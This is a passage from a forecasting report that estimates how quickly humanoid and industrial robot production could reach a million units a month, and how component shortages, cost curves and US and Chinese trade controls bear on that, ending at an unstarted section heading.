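Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) announced in November that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or bins, at a warehouse in Georgia where it had been working since 2024. Even if the robots had moved every tote in 2025, that would be about 430 per weekday, which a person moving one a minute would finish in just over seven hours. Digit also had the advantage of a separate work area, since The Robot Report noted in 2024 that it was not working with or near people.

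High reliability matters because factory jobs repeat quickly. A robot that takes 19 seconds per task does about 190 an hour. At 99% reliability it fails about twice an hour, while at 99.99% it fails about once every 53 hours. A single failure can stop a line that dozens of people work on. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. This is impressive because flexible cables are notoriously hard for robots to handle, but someone still has to deal with one bad connection in every hundred.

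Many trial robots also spend time away from the factory. When a reporter from 潮新闻 visited a plant of the carmaker Zeekr, the humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for more adjustments. Other manufacturers turned down visits, most often because their robots were also back in the laboratory being adjusted.

### From robots to workers

The labour that a fleet supplies, measured in people working eight-hour days, is

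workers = robots × speed relative to a person × hours worked per day ÷ 8

If 10,000 robots work at 40% of human speed, the middle of UBTech's range, for 16 hours a day, their longer day makes up for most of their slower speed. They do the work of 10,000 × 0.4 × 16 ÷ 8 = 8,000 people on eight-hour shifts, or 0.8 workers per robot.

Sixteen hours of work a day is a fairly generous assumption for present batteries. The consultancy Bain puts a humanoid's running time at up to two hours per charge, according to EMSNow's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*. A robot that worked for two hours and then charged for one would barely reach 16 hours a day, though swapping batteries would be quicker than charging them.

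The larger assumption is that the robots can do the whole job. If they can do only half of it, and the factory can rearrange the work so that people do the other half, the 8,000 falls to 4,000. If every workstation still needs a person to clear faults or change the robot's hands, the factory saves almost no labor. If each of two shifts needs one minder for every ten robots, the factory would need 2,000 minders, leaving a net saving of 6,000 people. But robots can work seven days a week rather than the five that people work, which would raise the 8,000 to 11,200.

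The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the labour the industry now adds. IDC's breakdown leaves 31% of shipments for other kinds of work, or about 1,600 of the 5,300 humanoids that makers shipped each month in the third quarter of 2026. If each did the work of 0.8 people, they would add the labour of about 1,300 people a month. The real figure is probably well below that, because many of these robots are on trial or greet visitors.

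Better robots could raise the total without new factories. A humanoid that worked at human speed for 20 hours a day would replace 2.5 workers, three times as many as in the example. That would have the same effect as 1.6 doublings of the fleet.

### Why demand depends on capability

A factory buys a robot if the labour it saves is worth more than the robot costs. Suppose a worker costs a Chinese factory 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a year. UBTech's full-size robots sold for about 640,000 yuan each in the first half of 2026. A robot that does the work of 0.8 workers would take eight years to pay for itself, not counting repairs, electricity and setup. Few buyers would count on a humanoid lasting that long. UBTech hopes its robots will reach 80% of human performance by 2027. At that level, the same robot working 20 hours a day would replace two workers and pay for itself in just over three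 years.

Demand is unlikely to rise smoothly as robots improve. A robot that can do 90% of a job may still need a person beside it for the rest, so automating the last 10% brings most of the savings. Once a robot can replace a worker at a fraction of the cost, Denain and Rivière expect nearly unlimited demand, and a lack of money would no longer limit production. Before then, a maker that built a plant for a million robots a month would probably be unable to sell most of its robots.

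Some of today's industrial orders have little to do with saving money. Tam told the Financial Times that manufacturers were rushing to buy humanoids because they feared falling behind competitors such as Tesla. These orders help fill the first production lines and provide data from real workplaces, but they could stop if the robots don't improve.

Even capable humanoids might find a limited market in factories. Chan points out that many factories may not need many humanoids because they already have robotic arms for repetitive work. Rivière and Denain say a humanoid is rarely the best robot for an industrial job. These are good reasons to doubt that humanoids will soon replace welding arms. They apply less to a sudden build-up, when new and converted plants would have many jobs that nobody had yet had time to automate. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa, sees a use for humanoids in factories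 that were not designed for automation.

### How fast robot control is improving

Most leading developers now control their robots with foundation models, large AI models that learn from broad data such as video, text and recorded robot movements before further training on a particular task. Rivière and Denain report that the Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Broad training matters for demand because a factory with hundreds of different jobs can't wait for engineers to build a new system for each one.

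The main obstacle is poor transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Physical Intelligence, an American company, has made some of the clearest progress. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes that model did nearly as well as one trained in those same homes. But on difficult manual tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. For most of these tasks, the company had collected less than nine hours of specific training data, so there may be plenty of room to improve.

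Robots can improve quickly at a single task. In an earlier one-hour demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, Figure's robot sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. TechRadar reported that Figure claimed human speed, about three seconds per package, for its 2026 livestream, in which three robots took turns. The robots still made mistakes. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. If it takes all three robots to staff one position around the clock, each replaces one eight-hour worker, because people would also need three shifts.

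The range of tasks is growing too. Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 will now pick loose parts out of large containers and sort them into a trolley for the assembly line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) reports that the robot's Helix 02 model controls its hands, arms, torso and feet together, so it can pick up thin parts and then pull a heavy cart. This work is much harder than loading sheet metal, but Figure has so far published only a first demonstration, with no speed or failure rate.

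Each new job still takes a lot of human work. Engineers at Longcheer fixed about 60 problems, including collisions and lost commands, between the first trials in December 2025 and the June livestream, although AGIBOT advertises that it can fit a G2 into a production line within 36 hours. Li said that algorithm engineers still had to train the robots for every new application. Eric Guo, who heads the Shenzhen robot maker AI² Robotics, told Chan that it could take years to scale up the collection of varied enough training data.

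On this evidence, robots that match people at many fixed factory tasks could be common within a year or two, but there is much less reason to expect robots that can do most manual work by then. Superhuman AI might solve the control problem much sooner, as the scenarios assume. But makers shipped only about 57,000 humanoids between the start of 2024 and September 2026, and many of those are too small for factory work. Even if all of them could work at human speed for 20 hours a day, they would do the work of about 140,000 people.

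## How many doublings separate today's output from a million robots a month?

Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026, and that rate would have to double 7.6 times to reach a million. Industrial robots are 4.3 doublings short. Drones and wheeled robots are already past a million a month. The gap therefore depends mostly on which machines count as robots, and much less on which research firm's humanoid count is correct.

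### The calculation

For each baseline, the table converts a count to a monthly rate, divides a million by that rate and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result.

| Baseline | Robots | Months | Robots a month | 1 million ÷ monthly rate | Doublings to 1 million | Doublings to 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2025 | 16,000 | 12 | 1,333 | 750 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Humanoids, first half of 2026, lowest count | 19,100 | 6 | 3,183 | 314 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
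| Humanoids, first half of 2026, highest count | 40,000 | 6 | 6,667 | 150 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Humanoids, third quarter of 2026 | 16,000 | 3 | 5,333 | 188 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| Industrial robots, 2025 | 603,000 | 12 | 50,250 | 20 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Seven doublings multiply output by 128 and eight multiply it by 256. The third-quarter ratio of 188 lies between the two, at 7.55 doublings.

The third-quarter count may leave out the robots Tesla builds for its own use. Including them would shorten the gap to 7.1 or 7.2 doublings.

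Raising the target to five million a month adds 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5) to every row. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects demand to reach around a billion robots a year if robots can truly replace human workers. Todd counted almost 17 doublings from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. About 14 remain from the third-quarter rate.

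### Which robots count

Denain and Rivière estimate output and recent growth for five kinds of robot. The last column shows how long each kind would take, counting from mid-2025, to reach a million a month if its output kept growing at the same pace.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Gap to a million a month | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Time to a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 9.6 doublings | 6 months | 4.8 years |
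| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 7.2 doublings | 10 months | 6 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 4.4 doublings | 98 months | 36 years |
| Drones | 16 million | Already past it | 33 months | |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | Already past it | 42 months | |

Robotic arms need the fewest doublings of the three kinds still below the target, but at present growth rates they would take by far the longest to reach it. Even a few doublings can take a long time if customers have no reason to buy more.

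*AI 2027* counts every new kind of robot in its million a month, so none of these categories matches that figure exactly. Vacuum cleaners clearly don't belong, and most of today's drones probably don't either. The closest match is industrial robots and humanoids, which together come to about 55,600 a month, 4.2 doublings short of a million.

About one in ten of those machines is a humanoid. If humanoids were also a tenth of the scenario's million, their output would have to double 4.2 times from the third-quarter rate, or 6.6 times if they were half. The scenario doesn't give the mix, but many of its new robots stay in one place, which favours the lower figure.

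Autonomous vehicles, which the scenario also counts, could close almost all of the gap. Todd puts world car production at about 90 million a year, so carmakers would make a million autonomous vehicles a month if about 13% of new cars were self-driving. But self-driving cars can only move materials between factories, not build the factories, so a total made up mostly of cars would miss the point of the scenario.

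The gap is wider if only humanoids shipped to factories, warehouses and logistics firms count. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 13% of humanoid shipments, and warehousing and logistics took 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). That comes to about 660 robots a month, or 10.6 doublings short of a million. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026). Counterpoint Research expects logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027, which would be a very fast change. But this definition is probably too strict for measuring production capacity, because a line that builds full-size robots for theme parks could also build them for factories.

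Superhuman AI designs the "new kinds of robot" in 2028, so their output today is zero, and doubling zero never gives a million. The current output of existing robots is therefore used as a stand-in for the suppliers, workers and assembly lines that would switch to the new designs.

### From doublings to dates

Humanoid production needs 7.6 doublings to reach a million robots a month. If we count from mid-August 2026, the midpoint of the third quarter, the date it would get there depends heavily on the doubling time.

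| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The pace the slowdown ending requires | 1.9 years | Mid-2028 |
| 6 months | Humanoid shipments over the year to the first half of 2026 | 3.8 years | Spring 2030 |
| 8 months | Humanoid shipments from the first half to the third quarter of 2026 | 5 years | Summer 2031 |
| 12 months | Tesla's car production in many of its growth years, according to Todd | 7.6 years | Early 2034 |
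| 32 months | 30% a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound | 20 years | 2046 |

The date when production reaches a million robots a month depends far more on the doubling time than on the baseline. At six months per doubling, the lowest first-half count gives May 2030 and the highest gives November 2029. Increasing the doubling time from six months to twelve delays the date by almost four years.

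In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by mid-2028 in the slowdown ending and by the end of 2028 in the race ending. Meeting the later date would require production to double every 3.8 months.

These averages understate how sudden the scenario's ramp is, because the special economic zones don't exist until 2028. In the slowdown ending, both countries have announced their zones by mid-February 2028. If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months until then, it will reach about 43,000 a month, and the remaining 4.6 doublings would have to fit into four and a half months, or about one a month. Including industrial robots, with growth at the rate the IFR forecasts, raises the February figure to around 104,000 a month, but output would still have to double every six weeks. In the race ending, if the zones opened in the middle of the year, humanoid output would have to double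 about every seven weeks until December.

Tesla's output of Optimus robots grew about that fast in the summer of 2026, but it started from only a few dozen a week. No maker has grown at a similar rate when it was already making tens of thousands a month.

Announcements and forecasts can go on the same scale.

| Output | Robots a month | Doublings short of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's goal of 75,000 a year | 6,250 | 7.3 |
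| IDC's April forecast for 2030, over 510,000 a year worldwide | 42,500 | 4.6 |
| IDC's September forecast for 2030, over 750,000 a year worldwide | 62,500 | 4.0 |
| One full line making a million a year, as Tesla plans in Fremont | 83,000 | 3.6 |
| "Clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, according to Denain and Rivière | 125,000–250,000 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Plausible by the end of 2030, according to Denain and Rivière | 417,000–833,000 | 0.3–1.3 |

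A million robots a month is twelve times the full output of Tesla's Fremont line. The line's full output is about sixteen times what the whole industry shipped each month in the third quarter.

The two estimates for the end of 2030 assume that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand then soars. For humanoids alone, Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, and think anything above 15 million would need things to go unusually well. A million a month is 12 million a year, just above their plausible range. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million a year. If the two industries didn't compete for the same parts, humanoids and quadrupeds together could pass a million a month by then.

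Their starting assumption that humanoid output would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 looks safe. Makers would reach that level from the third-quarter rate even if the doubling time lengthened to ten months.

Denain and Rivière's estimates exclude superhuman AI and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. The slowdown ending reaches a million robots a month two and a half years before the end of 2030. It takes only a few months from the start of the build-up, compared with three years in their case. AI management of the expansion, or a looser definition of a robot, would have to account for that difference.

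Even the slower forecasts may eventually involve a million robots a month. A participant in Asterisk's debate expects going from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. Building 100 million in 20 years requires an average of 417,000 a month, and since output would start near zero, it would probably pass a million a month before the 20 years were over. But that period would begin only once the prototype existed, and this participant doesn't think one is close.

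### Why the doublings are not equally hard

The first four doublings from the third-quarter rate would raise output to about 85,000 humanoids a month. Tesla's Fremont line could supply almost all of that increase if it reached full speed. The remaining 3.6 doublings would take another eleven lines of the same size. After the first line, the industry would have completed more than half of the doublings but would still need to build over 90% of the new capacity.

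This is partly why Denain and Rivière doubt a straight extrapolation of the humanoid trend. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would also overtake today's car output of 90 million a year only about a year and a half after reaching a million a month, which is implausible. Growth has to slow at some point, but we can't tell from the trend whether that will happen before or after output reaches the target.

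The later doublings may be easier in some ways, because the first large production line needs a finished design, tested suppliers and trained managers, which the second can draw on. A million robots a month would also use little material by the standards of heavy industry. Todd assumes that a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and a car 1,500, so 12 million humanoids a year would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars the world makes. If converted car factories made humanoids half as efficiently as they make cars, this output would take about 1.4% of the car industry's capacity by weight.

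Todd concludes that converted car factories could perhaps make a billion robots a year in under five years, though he says it could take much longer and that a single part, such as a sensor, might delay production. Weight is a reasonable guide to how much metal and floor space a factory needs, but not to how hard precision parts are to make, since a robot hand is lighter than a car door but harder to make.

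### What Wright's law implies for cost

Each doubling should also make robots cheaper. Wright's law, which takes its name from a 1936 study of aircraft production, holds that the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production (the number ever made) doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − percentage fall)ⁿ

Wright found that aircraft costs fell about 20% with each doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). Todd uses the same rate for humanoids, based on solar power and on estimates of 5% to 40% in other industries. At that rate, 7.6 doublings would reduce the cost to 0.8^7.6, or 18%, of the original. The table applies several rates to a robot that costs $30,000 to make.

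| Fall per doubling | Example | Cost after 7.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Todd's low case | $20,000 |
| 20% | Aircraft in Wright's study | $5,500 |
| 40% | Todd's high case | $600 |
| 50% | ARK Invest's estimate for robots | $150 |

Forethought lists the last estimate, from the investment firm ARK, but notes that ARK published no raw data and that no trustworthy cost curve for robots exists. ARK's estimate is hard to believe over this many doublings because it implies that an 80-kilogram machine would cost $150. That is less than $2 a kilogram, which would barely cover the metal. The 20% rate is easier to defend, since it halves costs in about three doublings, the same as Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole.

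An 80% fall in costs would change who buys robots. If UBTech cut its prices in line with costs, a full-size humanoid in a Chinese factory would pay for itself in about a year and a half instead of about eight years. The build-up would also be easier to finance. At $30,000 each, the robots shipped in the third quarter cost about $160 million a month. A million robots a month at $5,500 each would cost $5.5 billion, so spending would have to double only 5.1 times while output doubled 7.6 times.

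Wright's law is based on doublings of the total number of robots ever made, but the 7.6 doublings are in monthly output. For humanoids, the two figures are close. Makers had shipped about 57,000 from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. If output doubled every six months, that total would reach about 8.7 million by the time production hit a million a month, which is 7.2 doublings. If output doubled every three months, the total would be only half as large at that point. That is 6.3 doublings, so costs would have fallen by 75% instead of 80%.

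For industrial robots the difference is much larger. The world already has 5 million of them in use, according to IFR (2026), and has made more than that. If output doubled every year until it reached a million a month, factories would add about 16 million, roughly quadrupling the cumulative total at most. Those two or so doublings would cut costs by 37% at the 20% rate. Mistakenly using the 4.3 doublings of monthly output would give 62%.

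It is also uncertain how much of the fall in cost comes from experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the law on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* It often predicted costs no better than assuming a steady fall each year. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. Wartime production avoids much of that problem, since armies ordered weapons out of need and not because prices had dropped. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) therefore studied the Second World War in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and found that experience and outside technical progress mattered about equally. If only half of the 20% effect comes from experience (on a logarithmic scale), 7.6 doublings would cut costs by 57%, and the rest of the fall would depend on better technology.

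Raw materials also limit the savings. Wright found that their cost fell by only about 5% per doubling, although it may already have been close to its minimum. If materials make up a quarter of a robot's cost and all other costs fall by 20% per doubling, the total falls by 69% over the whole increase in output, and materials then make up more than half of the remaining cost.

The little evidence from robots so far is contradictory. Unitree's estimated cost per humanoid fell by only about 16% between 2023 and 2025, while its cumulative sales rose from five robots to 5,632. That is ten doublings, with a saving of less than 2% each. But five robots is too small a base for a reliable rate, and Unitree had probably already learned how to make cheap motors and gearboxes by building robot dogs. Figure cut the cost of its humanoid by 90% between two models while building very few robots, mainly by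 redesigning parts for moulds and stamping. At this stage a new design can save more than several doublings of production, but Figure could make the switch to moulding and stamping only once.

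## Which parts and materials would run short first?

High-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, would probably run short before any other part. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 42,000 a month, even if no other industry used any. A million humanoids a month would take 24 times today's output of the scarcest types. The limit of 42,000 a month is about eight times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, so reducers aren't limiting production yet. If shipments kept doubling every six months, they would reach that limit in early 2028.

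### What goes into a humanoid

Actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid robot's parts, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. McKinsey puts sensors at another 10–20%. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* counts 28 to 44 actuators per robot. Tesla's Optimus has more than 28, not counting the small ones in its hands, according to Robotics 24/7's *Joint actuators play a crucial role in humanoid robot power*.

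An electric motor spins fast but weakly. In a rotary actuator, a reducer converts that spin into the slow, strong turning that a shoulder or wrist needs. In a linear actuator, the motor turns a long screw, which moves a nut along its length, and the nut pushes a lever in the limb. Firgelli's *The Mechanical Reality Check* gives the knee as the main use for linear actuators, because the knee carries the robot's weight and takes the shock of every step. The screw may run on steel balls (a ball screw) or on threaded rollers (a planetary roller screw). Roller screws can carry heavier loads.

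Each joint also needs an encoder to measure its angle. Many joints have a torque sensor too, which measures twisting force and lets the robot detect when it is pushing against something. Motion controllers coordinate the motors. The rest of the machine is mostly a battery, cameras, wiring, a frame and a computer that runs the AI model.

### How many robots today's parts could support

Denain and Rivière estimate a ceiling for each part:

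humanoids a year = world output of the part ÷ number of that part in each humanoid

For planetary reducers, which have one of the lowest ceilings, the sum is 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000.

| Reducer | How it works | Where it goes | Number per humanoid | World output a year | Ceiling (humanoids a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Small gears circle a central gear | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 6 | 3 million | 500,000 |
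| Cycloidal | A disc rolls around inside a ring of pins | Elbows | 4 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | A thin toothed cup flexes to mesh with a rigid ring | Wrists and fingers | 12 (implied) | 12 million | 1 million |

The target of 12 million humanoids a year is above every ceiling they give for a part in short supply.

| Part | Ceiling (humanoids a year) | Increase needed for 12 million | Doublings |
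|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold | 4.6 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold | 3.6 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold | 3.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold | 3.0 |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | 4.8-fold | 2.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3.2-fold | 1.7 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

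If reducer output rose tenfold and nothing else changed, shortages of torque sensors and encoders would cap production at 1.25 million humanoids a year, only about 2.5 times the present limit.

Most other parts are plentiful. Each year, factories make about 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings, 31 billion MEMS sensors (tiny devices that measure things like motion) and about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 12 million of them would use about 1.2% of that battery capacity. Denain and Rivière don't list the robot's main computer among the parts likely to run short either, though robot makers would have to compete with data centres for advanced chips.

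The reducer gap shrinks if most of the million robots a month are simpler than humanoids. A million humanoids a month, with 22 reducers each, would need 264 million reducers a year. If only a tenth were humanoids and the rest were factory arms with six reducers each, the total would fall to about 91 million, which is 5.4 times the present output of all three types, or 2.4 doublings. Including machine tools, drones and vehicles, which *AI 2027* also counts as robots, could lower the total further.

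### How far to trust the ceilings

The ceilings are too high because they assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. Industrial robots already use many of the same reducers. At six per arm, the 603,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 would have needed up to 3.6 million reducers, about a quarter of the world's cycloidal and strain wave output by Denain and Rivière's count. Chip-making equipment, machine tools and medical devices also use these reducers. In an emergency, a government might divert reducers from these industries, but it could hardly take them from factory arms and machine tools if the build-up needs more of both.

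Denain and Rivière say their figures for screws, sensors, encoders and motors are probably lower bounds because manufacturers release so little data. Reducer counts could also miss some production because companies such as Unitree make their own.

The estimate for strain wave reducers might still be too high. *Harmonic Drive Systems stock (JP3608600008)* (2026) cites a market-research figure of 2.41 million strain wave reducers (also called harmonic drives) made in 2024, a fifth of the 12 million that Denain and Rivière use. The market researchers may have left out cheaper makers or used a narrower definition. But if industrial robots take at most 3.6 million reducers, other machines would have to use more than 10 million cycloidal and strain wave reducers a year to account for the higher figure, which seems like a lot. If only 2.41 million strain wave reducers are made a year, they would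 run out first, at about 200,000 humanoids a year, which is 5.9 doublings away from a million a month.

Hands are another large uncertainty. Denain and Rivière's parts list describes a low- to mid-range robot without very dexterous hands. They estimate that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand and say that designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that pioneered strain wave reducers in robotics, gives a lower count. According to *Harmonic Drive Systems*, from the investment blog humanoidalpha, the company expects about 12 reducers in a pair of arms, at least 8 in the legs and about 15 in a five-fingered hand. Two such hands would raise the total from about 20 to about 50.

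However, tripling the number of reducers per robot wouldn't simply cut the ceiling to a third, because a finger can't use the same reducer as a thigh. The parts maker MinebeaMitsumi built its robot hand around a reducer measuring 13 by 13 millimetres, according to its *Presentation Transcripts*. Dexterous hands would mostly create demand for a separate product, and existing reducer plants may be of little use for making it. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) also lists tactile sensors, which give a hand its sense of touch, among the critical components, but Denain and Rivière give no ceiling for them.

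Simple hands may be enough for a while. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where robots can do much of the work without human-like fingers. They also note that better software has let robots do precise tasks with plain grippers. These points apply less well to the varied construction and assembly work in *AI 2027*.

Designers can also swap scarce parts for more plentiful ones. Humanoid.guide finds that rotary actuators dominate in arms and torsos and roller screws in legs that carry heavy loads, but that neither design has fully displaced the other. A maker short of roller screws could therefore build rotary legs, although these would need more reducers. Swapping one type of reducer for another would help only modestly. Even if all three types were interchangeable, the 17 million made each year would supply about 770,000 humanoids at 22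 each, 0.6 doublings above the present ceiling.

### How fast reducer makers are expanding

Harmonic Drive Systems is selling more reducers but not yet building much new capacity. Its results presentation for April to June, *2027年３月期 第1四半期 決算説明資料* (2026), reports sales of ¥16.7 billion (about $107 million), up 23.6% on a year earlier, and new orders of ¥24.1 billion. But capital spending fell 77%, to ¥573 million. The company plans to spend ¥6.6 billion over the full year, up from ¥4.8 billion, which is still less than the ¥7.1 billion it expects in depreciation.

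It has reason to be careful, because its sales peaked at ¥71.5 billion in the year to March 2023 and fell by 22% the next year, when it made a net loss of ¥24.8 billion, according to its annual report of June 2026. Sales had recovered to only ¥59.6 billion by March 2026, so it probably had idle machines it could use before it needed new ones. It now forecasts ¥74.5 billion for the current year, slightly above the peak, and may soon have to invest more.

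Humanoids are a small part of Harmonic Drive Systems' business. In November 2025 the company expected ¥2.5 billion of humanoid-related orders for the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). That equals about 4% of the year's sales. In its annual report, the company says that the market for AI robots is still forming and that adoption has differed from what it assumed in 2024. It has replaced its business plan with one for 2026–2030, which still treats AI robots as a main area for growth.

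Chinese makers are growing much faster. Their reducer output rose 73.3% in early 2026, a rate that would double it in about 15 months. Harmonic Drive Systems' sales company in China sold 18% less in January to March than a year earlier, which suggests that the growth is going to local rivals. If world output of planetary and cycloidal reducers grew at the Chinese rate, the 24-fold increase would take almost six years.

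Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under present plans. In a demand shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. A million a month, or 12 million a year, is towards the top of that range and would be possible only by the end of 2030. Even if all that growth came in the three years after a shock at the end of 2027, reducer output would double every 7 to 11 months. To supply a million humanoids a month by mid-2028, reducer makers would have to start now and double output every four months.

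### Why precision parts take time

Precision grinding is a large part of the difficulty. Heat treatment hardens the steel in gears and screws but warps it slightly, so the maker then has to grind the teeth or threads to their final shape, often to within a few micrometres. Grinding too fast overheats the steel and can soften it, which limits how much work one machine can do. Making more parts therefore requires more grinding machines, which also contain precision screws and bearings. Engineers then have to adjust each new line until it makes thousands of nearly identical parts, and robot makers have to test those parts for wear.

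All of this is easier than making computer chips. Denain and Rivière point out that reducer factories don't need clean rooms and work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres. They also expect Chinese manufacturers to keep disrupting the industry by investing heavily and accepting low margins, as they did in solar panels and car batteries. Many of them work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can change a design and test it quickly.

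Some companies are trying to avoid part of the machining. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, has finished testing a "formed" strain wave gearbox for humanoids and will be ready to make it at scale in 2027, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Forming presses or rolls metal into shape, which is generally much faster than cutting it. In September 2026, Harmonic Drive Systems and another Japanese company, NPR-Riken, agreed to develop a strain wave reducer made of resin, according to a list of filings from Daiwa Investor Relations. Resin gears might suit lightly loaded joints if they last long enough. If either approach works, growth in grinding capacity would be a poor guide to growth in robot output.

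### Magnets and Chinese export controls

The compact, powerful motors in robots use permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals, with small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to help them keep their strength when hot. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Three sets of Chinese export controls bear on an American ramp, and one of them remains fully in force.

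| Announced | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials going to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but the ban on exports to military users still applies |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with a licence required case by case |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment, certain industrial diamonds, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

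The October controls were due to return in November 2026, but China extended the pause by two months while it negotiated a trade deal with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A few weeks later, it similarly extended the pause on the 2024 controls, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

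China's export licensing of dysprosium and terbium matters most for motors, because China can slow or refuse exports without announcing a new policy. Manufacturers use synthetic diamond and other superhard materials to grind hard metals. If China let its ban on exporting these materials resume, American companies trying to replace Chinese reducers could have trouble getting abrasives for their grinding machines.

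China seems very unlikely to license magnet materials for the robotic weapons that the United States builds in *AI 2027*. The United States would need large stockpiles, new refineries outside China or motors that use less of the scarce metals. Chinese factories wouldn't face this problem, so China's export controls would slow an American ramp-up much more than a Chinese one.

### American restrictions on foreign robots

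The United States has restricted trade too. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred approval of new models of foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids and quadrupeds. Most electronic devices need this approval before anyone can import or sell them. The rule doesn't affect previously approved models or purchases by the federal government (FCC, 2026). It also exempts fixed industrial robots, so American factories can keep importing robot arms.

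According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. American makers may still import individual actuators or batteries, but the cost of each one counts toward the robot's foreign share.

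Suppose actuators make up half the cost of a robot's components and every other part is American. A maker that imported all its actuators would fail the test. To pass, it would have to buy more than 30% of its actuators by value from American suppliers, and more than half from 2029. That would be difficult while so much of the growth in reducer production is in China.

The rule may be looser than this. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the component test doesn't apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, an exception Sidley's account doesn't mention. If a standard humanoid qualifies, an American plant could assemble it largely from Chinese parts and still sell it. A maker that fails the test can ask the Department of War for conditional approval until the start of 2028, but the firm thinks an application is very unlikely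 to succeed if the supply chain relies heavily on China.

For now the rule mainly stops American companies from buying the newest Chinese humanoids. Unitree can keep selling models approved before the rule, but a waiver for later changes covers only certain software updates, so those models will gradually fall behind. This could bring customers to American makers such as Agility, which has spare capacity, and give suppliers a reason to build reducer plants in the United States. It would also make a sudden American build-up harder, because companies couldn't import new Chinese designs.

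The federal government could still buy those designs, although the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would restrict the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). In an emergency, Washington could suspend its own restrictions, but it would still need China's permission to import Chinese dysprosium.

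## How fast can factories be built or converted?

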